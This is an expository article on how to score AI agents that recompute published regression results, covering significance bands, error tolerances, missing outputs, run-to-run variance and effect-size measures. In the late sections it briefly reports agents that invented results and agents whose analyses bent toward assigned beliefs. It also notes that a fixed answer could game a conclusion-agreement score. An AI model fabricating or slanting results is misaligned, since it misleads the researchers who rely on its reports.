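|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 25.26% | 31.58% | 58.77% | 70.18% |
| Off by one | 2.11% | 3.95% | 8.77% | 9.65% |
| Off by two | 0.53% | 0% | 3.51% | 2.63% |
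| Off by three | 1.05% | 0.66% | 7.02% | 1.75% |

The agent with econometric tools got the significance band right in 80 of 114 runs and was off by one band in 11, two bands in 3 and three bands in 2. The general agent got it right in 67 of 114 runs and was off by one band in 10, two bands in 4 and three bands in 8. Runs without a usable number apparently count as misses, as with the p-value tolerances, so the columns add up to less than 100 percent.

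The two agents made almost the same number of small errors in significance level, but the general agent moved a result between the top and bottom bands eight times, while the agent with tools did so only twice. The agent with tools had 13 more correct runs, about half because it made fewer of these large errors and half because it returned a p-value more often.

Coursework shows the same pattern more strongly. The general agent got 66.25 percent of significance levels right. It was off by three bands in 8.75 percent of runs but by one band in only 2.5 percent. The agent with tools got 85.42 percent right.

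The table gives only upper and lower limits on how many results crossed the 5 percent line. An error of two or three levels always crosses it, but an error of one level does so only when the result moves between one star and two. So the agent with tools changed whether the result was significant at 5 percent in between 5 and 16 runs, and the general agent did so in between 12 and 22.

Significance-level correctness is a looser test than the p-value tolerance of 0.01, which the agent with tools met in only 57 runs. In at least 23 other runs, the agent's p-value fell in the right band but was off by 0.01 or more. Two p-values below 0.01 can't be that far apart, so all of these runs involved weaker results, where the bands are wide. For example, a reported p-value of 0.95 counts as correct when the published one is 0.15.

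### Small errors that change the band and large ones that do not

A small error in a coefficient can change a result's significance level when a much larger error in another result does not. If a published result has a *z* of 1.96 and the agent's coefficient is 1 percent too small, the agent's *z* is 1.94. The p-value rises from 0.050 to 0.052, so the result loses a star, is no longer significant at the 5 percent level, and is marked wrong. If the published *z* is 4 and the agent's coefficient is 35 percent too small, the agent's *z* is 2.6. The p-value rises from 0.00006 to 0.009, but the result keeps all three stars and is marked correct.

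The size of the error needed to change the band depends on the published *z*. The next table assumes that the agent got the standard error and the sign right.

| Published *z* | Stars | Coefficient can shrink by | Coefficient can grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 100% | 64% |
| 1.8 | \* | 9% | 9% |
| 2.4 | \*\* | 18% | 7% |
| 4.0 | \*\*\* | 36% | No limit |
| 10.0 | \*\*\* | 74% | No limit |

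The training result has a *z* of 2.4. An agent that reports 13.0 instead of 12.0 is off by 8 percent, or 0.2 standard errors, but its result gains a third star. If the published *z* is 10, the agent could lose almost three quarters of the effect and stay in the same band. Scores on this measure therefore depend heavily on which results are in the test. If most are very strong, an agent can get the band right while running the wrong regression. If many are close to a cutoff, even rounding or a different small-sample correction can put a result in the wrong band.

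The size of a level error helps a little in identifying serious mistakes. An arbitrarily small change in *z* can cause a one-level error, but a three-level error requires *z* to move by at least 0.93. The general agent's eight three-level errors are therefore stronger evidence of a serious mistake than its ten one-level errors.

### Whether a change of band matters

Some statisticians object to sorting results into bands at all. In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) argue that the problem is more than arbitrary cutoffs, because even a large change in the significance level can correspond to a small change in the underlying estimate, well within the noise.

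Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, illustrates this with two independent studies that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant at the 5 percent level. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. That is about one standard error from zero, which is no evidence that the studies disagree, though a reader who compares only their significance may conclude that they do.

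Two runs of the same experiment could easily produce p-values three bands apart. In *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, Gelman (2016) takes p-values of 0.005, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.2, which happen to include one from each of the four bands. They correspond to *z* values of 2.8, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.3. The range of these *z* values is 1.5, close to the standard error of 1.4 for the difference between two independent experiments.

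Gelman and Stern's argument applies only partly to recomputation, where sampling error can't explain a gap. If a paper prints an estimate of 25 with a standard error of 10, and an agent gets 10 with the same standard error from the same records, either the agent or the paper's description is at fault. The agent's estimate is 1.5 standard errors from the printed one, so it falls within the limit of 1.96 that Kohler and colleagues use, but its level error of two would flag it. The argument does show that a level error is a poor measure of how much the evidence has changed.

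The main reply is that people act on thresholds, whether or not they should. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a blog post restating Gelman and Stern's argument, concedes that a bright-line rule needs a threshold somewhere. It compares this with the voting age, which lets someone who has just turned 18 vote but not someone a day younger, though the two hardly differ. If an editor or a replication project accepts claims at the 5 percent level, an agent that reports a p-value of 0.052 instead of 0.048 changes the decision.

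McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Abandon Statistical Significance* for dropping the threshold, which would also mean not scoring agents by it. That would be an improvement, but an evaluator who wants to know how readers will describe a result still needs the significance band. It would help to also report the gap between the agent's *z* and the published *z*. If the agent is off by one significance level and the gap is 0.02, the error is harmless unless somebody applies the cutoff mechanically. The same error with a gap of 1 suggests that the agent ran a different regression.

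### Separating errors from errors that change the decision

Psychologists already use a check that separates the two. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, introduced statcheck, a program that looks for p-values that don't fit the other numbers in the same sentence. It works in four steps:

1. It converts an article to plain text.
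2. It finds test results in the standard psychology format, such as "*t*(37) = −4.93, *p* < .001".
3. It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It marks a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

The researchers ran the program on 258,105 results from eight journals. It marked 9.7 percent of the p-values as inconsistent and 1.4 percent as grossly inconsistent, so about one inconsistency in seven changed the decision about significance. Among articles with results the program could read, 49.6 percent had at least one inconsistency and 12.9 percent had a gross one.

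Reporting both rates would help with agents too. The share of p-values outside a tolerance measures how often an agent departs from the published analysis. Some of those departures also change whether the result is significant, and the share of p-values on the wrong side of 0.05 measures how often that happens. Nuijten and colleagues also found gross inconsistencies easier to identify. When they compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles, agreement was 0.89 for gross inconsistencies and 0.76 for inconsistencies in general, where 1 is perfect agreement.

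Statcheck also sensibly allows for rounding. For example, it accepts an article that reports *t*(28) = 2.0 and *p* < .05. The p-value recalculated from 2.0 is 0.055, which would be a gross inconsistency, but the unrounded *t* could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which allows p-values from 0.0498 to 0.0613. An evaluator of agents could likewise accept any band that the printed numbers allow. A result printed as 0.020 (0.010) could have had either one star or two, so both should count as correct.

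P-values exactly at the threshold also need a rule. Nuijten and colleagues inspected 236 results reported as "*p* = .05" and found that researchers had treated 94.3 percent of them as significant. Statcheck therefore counts *p* = .05 as significant, although the usual star convention requires a p-value below 0.05. The finding is also direct evidence that researchers act on the threshold and tend to do so in their own favour.

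Statcheck is little use for most economics papers because it generally can't read results in tables. It also tests only whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other. If an author types an *F* statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03, the program flags the p-value even if it is right. An agent that runs the wrong regression but reports its output faithfully would pass. The same kind of check could still catch an agent that returns a coefficient of 12.0 and a standard error of 5.0 with a p-value of 0.065, since those three numbers can't all come from the same large-sample test.

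### One study under every measure

The coursework task on smoking and birth weight shows how far the measures can diverge. The standard solution is a coefficient of −207.73 with a standard error of 5.51, meaning babies of mothers who smoked weighed about 208 grams less. The table gives scores for three GPT-4o answers and for the alternative solution that Chen and colleagues allow, in which the final regression also includes the controls. The letter grades follow the scale of Kohler and colleagues: A for an error of up to 2 percent, B for up to 20 percent, C for up to 40 percent, D for up to 60 percent, and E for anything larger or a wrong sign.

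| | General agent | Stata script | Alternative with controls | Agent with econometric tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −103.76 | −218.90 | −212.99 | −207.86 |
| Standard error | 15.88 | 7.56 | 5.07 | 5.48 |
| Coefficient error | 50% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Exact match | No | No | No | No |
| Same sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance in standard errors | 18.9 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
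| Standard-error error | 188% | 37% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| P-value error | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Level error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade for coefficient | D | B | B | A |
| Grade for standard error | E | C | B | A |
| Partial replication | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perfect replication | No | No | No | Yes |

All four answers have the right sign and three stars, so they score the same on the measures based on signs, p-values and bands. Yet the general agent found only half the effect. Anyone who used its estimate to predict how much birth weights would rise if mothers stopped smoking would be off by a factor of two. Exact match doesn't separate the answers either, because even the agent with tools fails it.

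The harder comparison is between the two middle columns, whose coefficients both get a B. The Stata script used matching instead of the requested regression, and Chen and colleagues consider its estimates unreliable for that reason. The alternative with controls is a reasonable reading of the task but fails partial replication because of its standard error.

The limit of 1.96 standard errors barely separates these two. The published 95 percent confidence interval ends at −218.5, and the Stata script's −218.9 falls just outside it. If the standard error in the standard solution were slightly larger, both would pass. An evaluator can't reliably tell which method an agent used by comparing outputs, and so has to read the code or prepare a second reference value for each acceptable reading.

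GPT-4o's single-attempt Python script produced no estimate. It turned each value of every control, including continuous ones such as the mother's age, into a separate yes-or-no column. The resulting table had more than 112,000 columns and caused an error.

### Choosing a valid test

In the tasks so far, the agent knew which regression to run. In P-Bench, a benchmark that *Fisher-R1* introduced in August 2026, the agent has to choose the statistical test itself. The 425 tasks come from economics and biology papers and from teaching materials in medical statistics. The agent gets a research question, the hypotheses, a dataset and a description of the variables. It then runs its chosen test in R and returns a p-value and a decision at the 5 percent level.

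One economics task uses a trial of phone-based cognitive behavioural therapy for older people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India. The agent has to test whether the therapy reduced depression three weeks later. The reference analysis, a mixed-effects regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, gives a p-value of 0.876.

P-Bench gives each answer a Raw score and a Strict score. The Raw score requires only the right decision, so it is a significance-level score with two bands. The Strict score also requires the agent's p-value, converted to *z*, to be within 0.5 of the reference. In the therapy task, any p-value of 0.05 or more passes Raw, but only one above about 0.51 passes Strict.

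The next table gives the average share of single runs that passed, for selected models. A task counts as hard if it requires a method that needs careful specification, such as instrumental variables, or if the benchmark's creators deliberately added problems to the data.

| | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
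| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 and since superseded, reached the right decision on 58.3 percent of hard tasks, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. In nearly half of the runs with the right decision, its p-value was too far off to pass Strict. Widening the limit on the error in *z* from 0.5 to 1 raised its Strict score only to 38.4 percent, so about a third of its right decisions had a *z* that was off by 1 or more. These answers would count as correct in any score based on the decision alone.

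*Fisher-R1* also reports how often a model solved a task in at least one of three runs. This measure is nearly meaningless for a two-way decision, because random guessing would be right at least once in three tries 87.5 percent of the time. On easy tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B made the right decision in 48.1 percent of single runs and at least once in three runs for 86.2 percent of tasks, almost the same as random guessing.

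The Strict score requires the right decision as well as a close *z*, so it shares a weakness of the bands. An agent that reports a p-value of 0.051 when the reference is 0.049 fails both scores. Dropping the requirement for the right decision would fix this.

Neither score directly measures whether the agent chose a valid test. The researchers leave the method out of their own model's training reward because several tests may be defensible, and they expect an inappropriate test to be detectable from its p-value. This often works, as in one cancer genomics task where GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression, which found a highly significant association. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of outliers, found no significant association.

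A p-value that differs from the reference doesn't always indicate an invalid test. One of the simulated tasks used for training asks whether response times differ between two groups of servers. The reference is a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gives a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test compares averages and gives 0.071, which the researchers treat as the wrong conclusion. With 200 observations, a t-test isn't obviously invalid even for skewed data. Whether average response times differ is a different question, and it may be the one the servers' owner cares about.

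The researchers inspected one run per task for Fisher-R1-7B, the smaller version of their model, which failed the Strict standard on 213 of the 425 tasks. They attributed 78 of these failures to how the agent specified the statistical model or design, including 29 in which it chose the wrong method. Another 65 came from mishandled data problems and 36 from runs that broke down. They found no case in which the agent had the right sample, model, weights and type of standard error but still miscalculated the p-value.

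## Missing answers, repeated runs and averages

Chen and colleagues appear to count runs with no usable p-value as wrong in the significance rates they published in June 2025. On published papers, such runs make up about 16 percent of runs for the agent with econometric tools and 71 percent for the one-attempt Python scripts, so excluding them changes which set-up scores highest.

### All runs or only usable ones

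The counts below were reconstructed from the published percentages. Those percentages fit 38 of the 45 tasks, with five attempts per task for the Python scripts, four for the Stata scripts and three for the two agents.

| | Python script, one attempt | Stata script, one attempt | General agent | Agent with econometric tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 190 | 152 | 114 | 114 |
| Right band | 48 | 48 | 67 | 80 |
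| Wrong band | 7 | 7 | 22 | 16 |
| No usable p-value | 135 | 97 | 25 | 18 |
| Right, as a share of all runs | 25.3% | 31.6% | 58.8% | 70.2% |
| Right, as a share of usable outputs | 87.3% | 87.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The agent with econometric tools leads when every run counts, while the plain scripts lead when only usable outputs count. The share of all runs estimates how likely a new run is to give the right band, which a journal would want to know before using the agent on every paper it accepts. The share of usable outputs estimates how likely a p-value is to be in the right band if the run produces one, which is more useful to somebody who already has the agent's answer and has to decide whether to trust it.

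The scripts' lead on usable outputs is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more accurate without tools. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 even if all the runs were independent. The scripts may also have finished mainly the easier tasks. For example, on a test with 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones, a script might finish only the easy ones and get 27 right, or 90 percent of its usable outputs. An agent might finish all 100 and get 29 of the easy tasks and 49 of the hard ones right, or 78 percent. The agent would have the lower score despite solving more of both the easy and the hard tasks. Comparing the two only on tasks that both finished would avoid this problem.

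Still, a crash is easier to notice than a wrong number. The Python scripts put a result in the wrong band in 3.7 percent of all runs, compared with 14.0 percent for the agent with tools. A user who can easily rerun a crashed script might therefore prefer the scripts. But rerunning only helps if the failures are random, and a script that fails because GPT-4o can't code a particular estimator will probably fail again.

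Code that runs does not always produce a usable output. The agent with tools ran without crashing in 126 of 135 runs on the full set of tasks, but 18 runs had no usable p-value, so at least nine runs finished without returning one. The same calculation gives at least 15 such runs for the general agent.

A missing p-value has no error, so median errors leave out failed runs unless an evaluator assigns those runs an error, such as 1, the largest possible for a p-value. With that value, the median for the agent with tools would rise from 0.0026 to roughly 0.01, because only half of its 114 runs were within 0.01. The median for the Python scripts would rise from 0.0001 to 1, because more than half of their runs had no p-value. The published medians therefore describe the typical error among runs that produced a p-value, and they should be reported with a completion rate.

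### Completion rates

Kohler and colleagues report completion rates for all seven agents in their 2026 test. An item counts as complete if the agent returned a usable number, right or wrong.

| Scaffold and model | Tables | All cells | Coefficients | Standard errors | P-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 95% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 95% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 92% |
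| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 91% | 85% | 84% | 80% | 91% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 93% | 76% | 79% | 57% | 84% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 95% | 77% | 84% | 64% | 67% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 88% | 86% | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 86% | 66% | 67% | 55% | 56% |

Every agent produced something for at least 92 percent of papers, but the rate for individual cells fell as low as 66 percent. Counting only the papers with some output can therefore miss many empty cells. On mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 returned 79 percent of the coefficients but only 57 percent of the standard errors, so many of its coefficients had no standard error.

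GPT-5.4 on OpenCode matched the sign of 91 percent of the coefficients it produced. It produced 86 percent of the coefficients it had to find, so it got the right sign for about 78 percent of the total. For GPT-5.4 on mini-SWE-agent, the same calculation lowers the score from 75 percent to 59 percent. The gap between the best and worst sign scores grows from 16 to 19 percentage points.

The number of coefficients assessed also differs between agents. The counts and percentages imply that Kohler and colleagues assessed each agent on between 3,600 and 4,200 of the 5,149 published coefficients. If the coefficients left out for one agent were harder than those left out for another, even the completion rates are not quite comparable.

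### Letter grades

Kohler and colleagues grade every number in a table by its percentage error, from A for less than 2 percent to E for 60 percent or more or a wrong sign. A missing number gets an F. They count an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 0 for an F. They average the points in each table, leaving out the Fs, and turn the result back into a letter, where 4.5 or more is an A, 3.5 up to 4.5 is a B, and so on. They average the table grades in the same way to get a grade for the paper.

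Leaving out the Fs can raise the average a lot. Suppose an agent fills in six cells of a ten-cell table and earns four As and two Bs. Those six cells average 28 / 6 = 4.67, which is an A. If the four empty cells count as zero, the average is 28 / 10 = 2.8, which is a C.

With Fs left out, the highest share of papers with an A was about a fifth, and the highest share with an A or a B was 63 percent. When Kohler and colleagues counted the Fs, grades fell and a different agent took the lead at the paper level, probably Claude Code, which filled in the most cells. In a regression that counts the Fs and compares agents on the same papers at equal token use, GPT-5.4 on OpenCode scored 0.20 points below Claude Code, with a standard error of 0.13, so the gap could easily be chance. The average paper grade across the regression's 333 runs was 2.54 out of 5, which is barely a C.

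Each table has equal weight within a paper. If an agent earns an A on a table with 100 cells and an E on a table with four, the paper averages 3 and gets a C, although 96 percent of its cells are nearly exact. Equal weighting is sensible if the small table holds the main result, but less so if it holds a minor check. Pooling all the cells instead gives more weight to papers with more coefficients. The papers have between 8 and 384 coefficients each, so the largest counts 48 times as much as the smallest in a pooled score such as sign agreement.

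Grades limit the influence of extreme errors, because an answer that is 100 times too large costs no more than one that is 61 percent off. But they also discard information:

- For the training coefficient of 12.0, answers of 12.3 and 14.3 both get a B, though one error is eight times the other.
- Only about a third of the cells are coefficients. Others hold standard errors, observation counts and R-squared values (the share of variation that a regression explains), and a correct observation count raises the average as much as a correct coefficient.
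- Rounding happens twice. Three tables that average 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5 become A, A and B, which makes the paper an A, although the unrounded numbers average 4.17, a B.

### How much a score could change by chance

Even with a fixed rule for missing answers, a score from a few dozen tasks is uncertain. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of independent results, an approximate 95 percent interval is

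*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 114 runs are three attempts at each of 38 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all 114 results were independent, the interval around a score of 70 percent would be about 8 percentage points either way. If the three attempts at each task always had the same outcome, there would be only 38 independent results, and the interval would be about 15 points either way.

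The number of independent results is probably somewhere between the number of tasks and the number of runs. It depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses this correlation to measure how inconsistent agents are from one trial to the next. With *m* attempts per task and an intraclass correlation of *r*, *n* runs are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent runs. With three attempts per task and an *r* of 0.5, 114 runs are equivalent to 57 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 12 points either way.

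The agent with tools was right 11 percentage points more often than the general agent. If we treat all runs as independent and the two agents as separate samples, the 95 percent interval for that difference is about 12 points either way, so even this favourable calculation does not rule out no difference between the agents. Comparing them task by task might narrow the interval, since both attempted the same tasks, but that requires the result for each task.

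More attempts per task cannot replace more tasks. They improve the estimate of how the agent does on these 38 regressions, but don't show whether these 38 resemble the rest of economics. If attempts at the same task gave the same result, running each task 100 times would still leave an interval of close to 15 points, though counting every run separately could make it look much narrower.

Published comparisons often rest on one run per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. With the same randomness per task, a 38-task test would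 have a standard deviation about 3.6 times as large as that of SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, or more than 5 points.

### The same agent on the same task

Kohler and colleagues measured this variation for replication. They had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 repeat their replications of 20 randomly chosen papers, for a total of three runs per paper. For more than 80 percent of tables, the best and worst grades were at most one letter apart. But when they compared each coefficient across pairs of runs, 25 to 32 percent of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 times the published standard error.

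These results are compatible because grades are coarse. Suppose the published coefficient is 50 with a standard error of 5, and one run returns 42 and another 58. Each is 16 percent from the published value, so both get a B, but they are 3.2 standard errors apart. A table grade also averages many cells, so one coefficient can change a lot without changing the grade. The comparison of grades also excludes Fs, so a table that the agent completed in one run and left empty in another does not count as unstable.

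The share of coefficients that changed between runs may be higher than the share of pairs of runs that differed by more than the limit. If two runs agree and the third is far away, two of the three pairs exceed the limit. If all unstable coefficients follow this pattern, 25 to 32 percent of pairs would correspond to 38 to 48 percent of coefficients. A user who runs the agent once can't tell whether that run is the outlier.

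Some of the variation probably comes from gaps in a paper that an agent has to fill by guessing. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party support. Claude Code assumed that codes A1 and A2 meant support for the Democrats, while GPT-5.4 on OpenCode correctly assumed that A4 and A5 did. Claude Code's result got a D and GPT-5.4's got a B. The same agent could well guess differently on its next attempt.

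Smaller technical choices can also change the results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had six models write data-analysis code in a single pass, and found that results differed even between runs with the same prompt and settings. In one step, the code had to keep the first occurrence of each record, and which records it kept depended on how it sorted ties. An agent that can inspect and revise its work may catch some of these problems, but tied records don't produce an error message.

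An agent may also finish a task in one run but not in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran agents in many configurations on four tasks, and 42 percent of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18 to 72 percent across tasks. A completion rate from a single run is therefore uncertain in the same way as an accuracy score. Among genuine attempts, five runs were enough on average to tell configurations apart, but the interval around any one configuration's mean score was still wide.

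Agreement between runs is not accuracy. An agent that picks the wrong dataset every time is perfectly consistent.

### Combining several runs into one score

One response to this variation is to run each task several times and average the results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies five times each. They converted every estimate to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, and averaged each study's five values. A study passed if its average was within 0.05 of the published effect.

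Eleven studies had no valid estimate in any of the five runs. Holtdirk and colleagues report that 24 percent of the other 169 studies passed, or 22 percent of all 180. With a looser limit of 0.20, the figures are 50 and 47 percent. Including the missing studies changes the score little because there are few of them. But a study counts as missing only if all five runs failed, so an agent that failed at random in half its runs would still return at least one estimate for 97 percent of studies.

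They also calculate uncertainty by study, so five runs of the same study do not count as five independent results. The 95 percent interval around 24 percent of 169 studies is about 18 to 31 percent.

The average of several runs can be within the error limit even when no single run is. If the published effect is 0.30 and five runs return 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, their mean is 0.30, although the closest run is off by 0.10. The average can also fail when most runs are right. Four runs of 0.30 and one of 0.80 have a mean of 0.40, which is outside the limit. The median would fail in the first case and pass in the second, so it seems the better choice when an occasional run is badly wrong.

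Averaging scores instead of estimates has a different drawback, because the average may not be close to the score of any single run. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, reported an average exact-match rate of 39.4 percent for Codex, which combined near-perfect runs with near-zero ones.

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting an optimistic and a pessimistic score alongside the average. The optimistic score is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* runs, and the pessimistic score is the share that it solves every time. Together they show differences in consistency between agents with the same average. For example, two agents might both average 70 percent. If one always solves the same 70 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, both its scores are 70 percent. If the other has a 70 percent chance of solving each task in each run, over three runs it solves 97 percent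 of tasks at least once and 34 percent every time.

### Variation when there is no reference value

Several studies in 2026 let agents choose which regression to run. These studies had no single correct estimate to compare with, so they measured the spread of the agents' estimates. A wide spread does not necessarily mean that any agent made a mistake.

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for an American stock fund and six questions about how the market had changed. One hundred agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. On the question about daily trading volume, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that volume fell about 5 percent a year. Both groups can be right, because dollar volume also rises with the share price.

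The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was 10.7 percentage points a year for volume. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that the range within either group was at most 0.25 points and that the choice of measure explained 95 percent of the variance. Across the six questions, the interquartile range was 0.6 to 15 times the median agent's standard error. One agent's standard error would therefore often have badly understated how much another agent's answer could differ.

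Averaging does not resolve such a disagreement. The median estimate for volume was growth of 5.8 percent a year, but if 16 of the 90 agents had counted shares instead, the median would have been a decline of nearly 5 percent. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares and the interquartile range fell to 1.7 points. The spread narrowed because the agents shared a habit, which is not evidence that counting shares is the better measure.

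In a replication, by contrast, the agent has to use the same measure as the paper. If the paper's volume is in dollars, an agent that counts shares gets the wrong answer, even if its choice is defensible, and 35 agents that all count shares are all wrong. Spread and error can therefore vary independently, so a low spread is no substitute for comparing the answers with a reference value.

Reviewing the methods of each analysis is no substitute either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned opposing beliefs about a question to Claude Code agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and had them analyse the same data. The agents tended to report results that fitted their assigned beliefs, yet 137 of the 160 analyses passed an AI review for major methodological errors. On immigration and support for welfare, the two sides still disagreed after the researchers shuffled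 the data to remove any real relationship.

Screening out analyses also changes the denominator. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and an AI auditor accepted 67 percent of them. The rejection rate was 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48 percent for Qwen3 Coder 480B. It also varied with the prompt, from about a fifth under ordinary instructions to more than half when the prompt asked for evidence in favour of the hypothesis. Results for accepted analyses alone therefore describe a selected group. In pilot runs, some agents confidently reported invented results, so a number in the right format may not come from a calculation.

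Even among accepted analyses, agents disagreed about the direction of an effect. But when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented specification of one earlier human analysis, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to, their estimates clustered around the original estimate. The specification settled most of the choices on which the agents had differed. The remaining spread came from details that the original analysts had not written down.

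## Agreement on the conclusion, and comparison with human researchers

An editor who asks whether a paper replicates may care more about whether its claim holds than whether the estimates match to the third decimal place. Some studies therefore score whether the agent reaches the same conclusion as the paper. They also convert results to a common scale, so that the same error limit can apply to an earnings regression and a psychology experiment. Comparisons between agents and human researchers who have reanalysed the same papers rely mainly on these two measures.

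### Conclusions and standardised effects

Agreement on the conclusion is the share of studies in which the reanalysis reaches the same verdict as the original. Holtdirk and colleagues allow three verdicts: the result supports the claim, opposes it or is inconclusive. The agent chooses one at the end of each run, and the majority verdict over five runs counts as its answer, with ties counted as inconclusive.

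The common scale is Cohen's *d*. For two groups, it is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Holtdirk and colleagues derive it from test statistics. For a t-statistic, the usual conversion is

*d* = 2*t* / √*df*

where *df* is the degrees of freedom, or the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. The training regression has 2,000 observations and four coefficients, including the intercept, so *d* is 2 × 2.40 / √1,996 = 0.107. Holtdirk and colleagues call an effect below 0.2 negligible and one of 0.8 or more large.

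The table applies both measures to the training result. For the verdicts, a result counts as supporting or opposing the claim only if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Answer | Coefficient (standard error) | Cohen's *d* | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12.0 (5.0) | 0.107 | | | Supports |
| Wrongly clustered by town | 12.0 (6.5) | 0.083 | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
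| Earlier year's prices | 9.6 (4.0) | 0.107 | Yes | Yes | Supports |
| Effect twice as large | 24.0 (5.0) | 0.215 | No | Yes | Supports |
| Training variable reversed | −12.0 (5.0) | −0.107 | No | No | Opposes |

An agent can come close to the published effect size and still reach a different conclusion, as the clustering error shows, or report twice the effect and reach the same conclusion. Because this version of *d* is calculated from the t-statistic, it doesn't change when an error scales the coefficient and standard error by the same proportion.

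The error limit also allows much larger gaps in the t-statistic when studies are large. A gap of 0.05 in *d* corresponds to about 0.25 in the t-statistic with 100 observations, 1.1 with 2,000 and 3.5 with 20,000. In the training study, any t-statistic from 1.28 to 3.52 passes, so the agent's result could have three stars or none. Under the looser limit of 0.20, an answer of zero passes whenever the published effect is 0.20 or less, as it is in this study.

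### 180 published studies

Holtdirk and colleagues took their 180 studies from SCORE, a project that collected and tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, mostly in psychology, political science and economics. Trained researchers wrote each claim as a plain sentence stating one relationship and its direction, but not the statistical method. The agent received this sentence, the full paper and a dataset, but not the original code. It had to commit to one analysis and run it, and it was told not to copy a statistic from the paper.

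These results are from June 2026, with five runs per study for each model. They exclude studies for which no run produced a valid effect size.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies scored | 169 | 174 | 170 |
| Same conclusion | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 24% | 34% | 31% |

The three models reach the papers' conclusions at almost the same rate but differ by up to 10 percentage points in how often they meet the strict effect-size limit. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the paper's conclusion in 80 percent of studies but came within 0.20 of its effect size in only 50 percent. In at least 30 percent of studies, then, it agreed with the conclusion while missing the effect by more than 0.20, which is enough to turn a negligible effect into a small one, or a small effect into a medium one.

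An agent could also score 100 percent on agreement with the conclusion, without opening the data, by always giving the same answer. Every claim in the set has a direction, and one of the three answers the agent can submit is "same conclusion as original study". The models' scores of 80 to 83 percent therefore don't measure how well they distinguish sound claims from unsound ones. Measuring that would require some claims that the data do not support, such as claims paired with shuffled data.

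The rule for assigning signs slightly inflates the effect-size scores. Holtdirk and colleagues count the agent's effect as negative only if the agent concludes that the effect is the opposite of the published one. If an agent gets a *d* of −0.08 in the training study and calls the result inconclusive, its effect counts as +0.08, which is within 0.05 of the published 0.107.

The fixed limit of 0.05 is also harder to meet for large effects. It allows an error of 50 percent when *d* is 0.1 but only 5 percent when *d* is 1.0. Claude Opus 4.7 met the limit for 29 percent of negligible effects and 33 percent of small ones, but for only 15 percent of medium and 16 percent of large ones.

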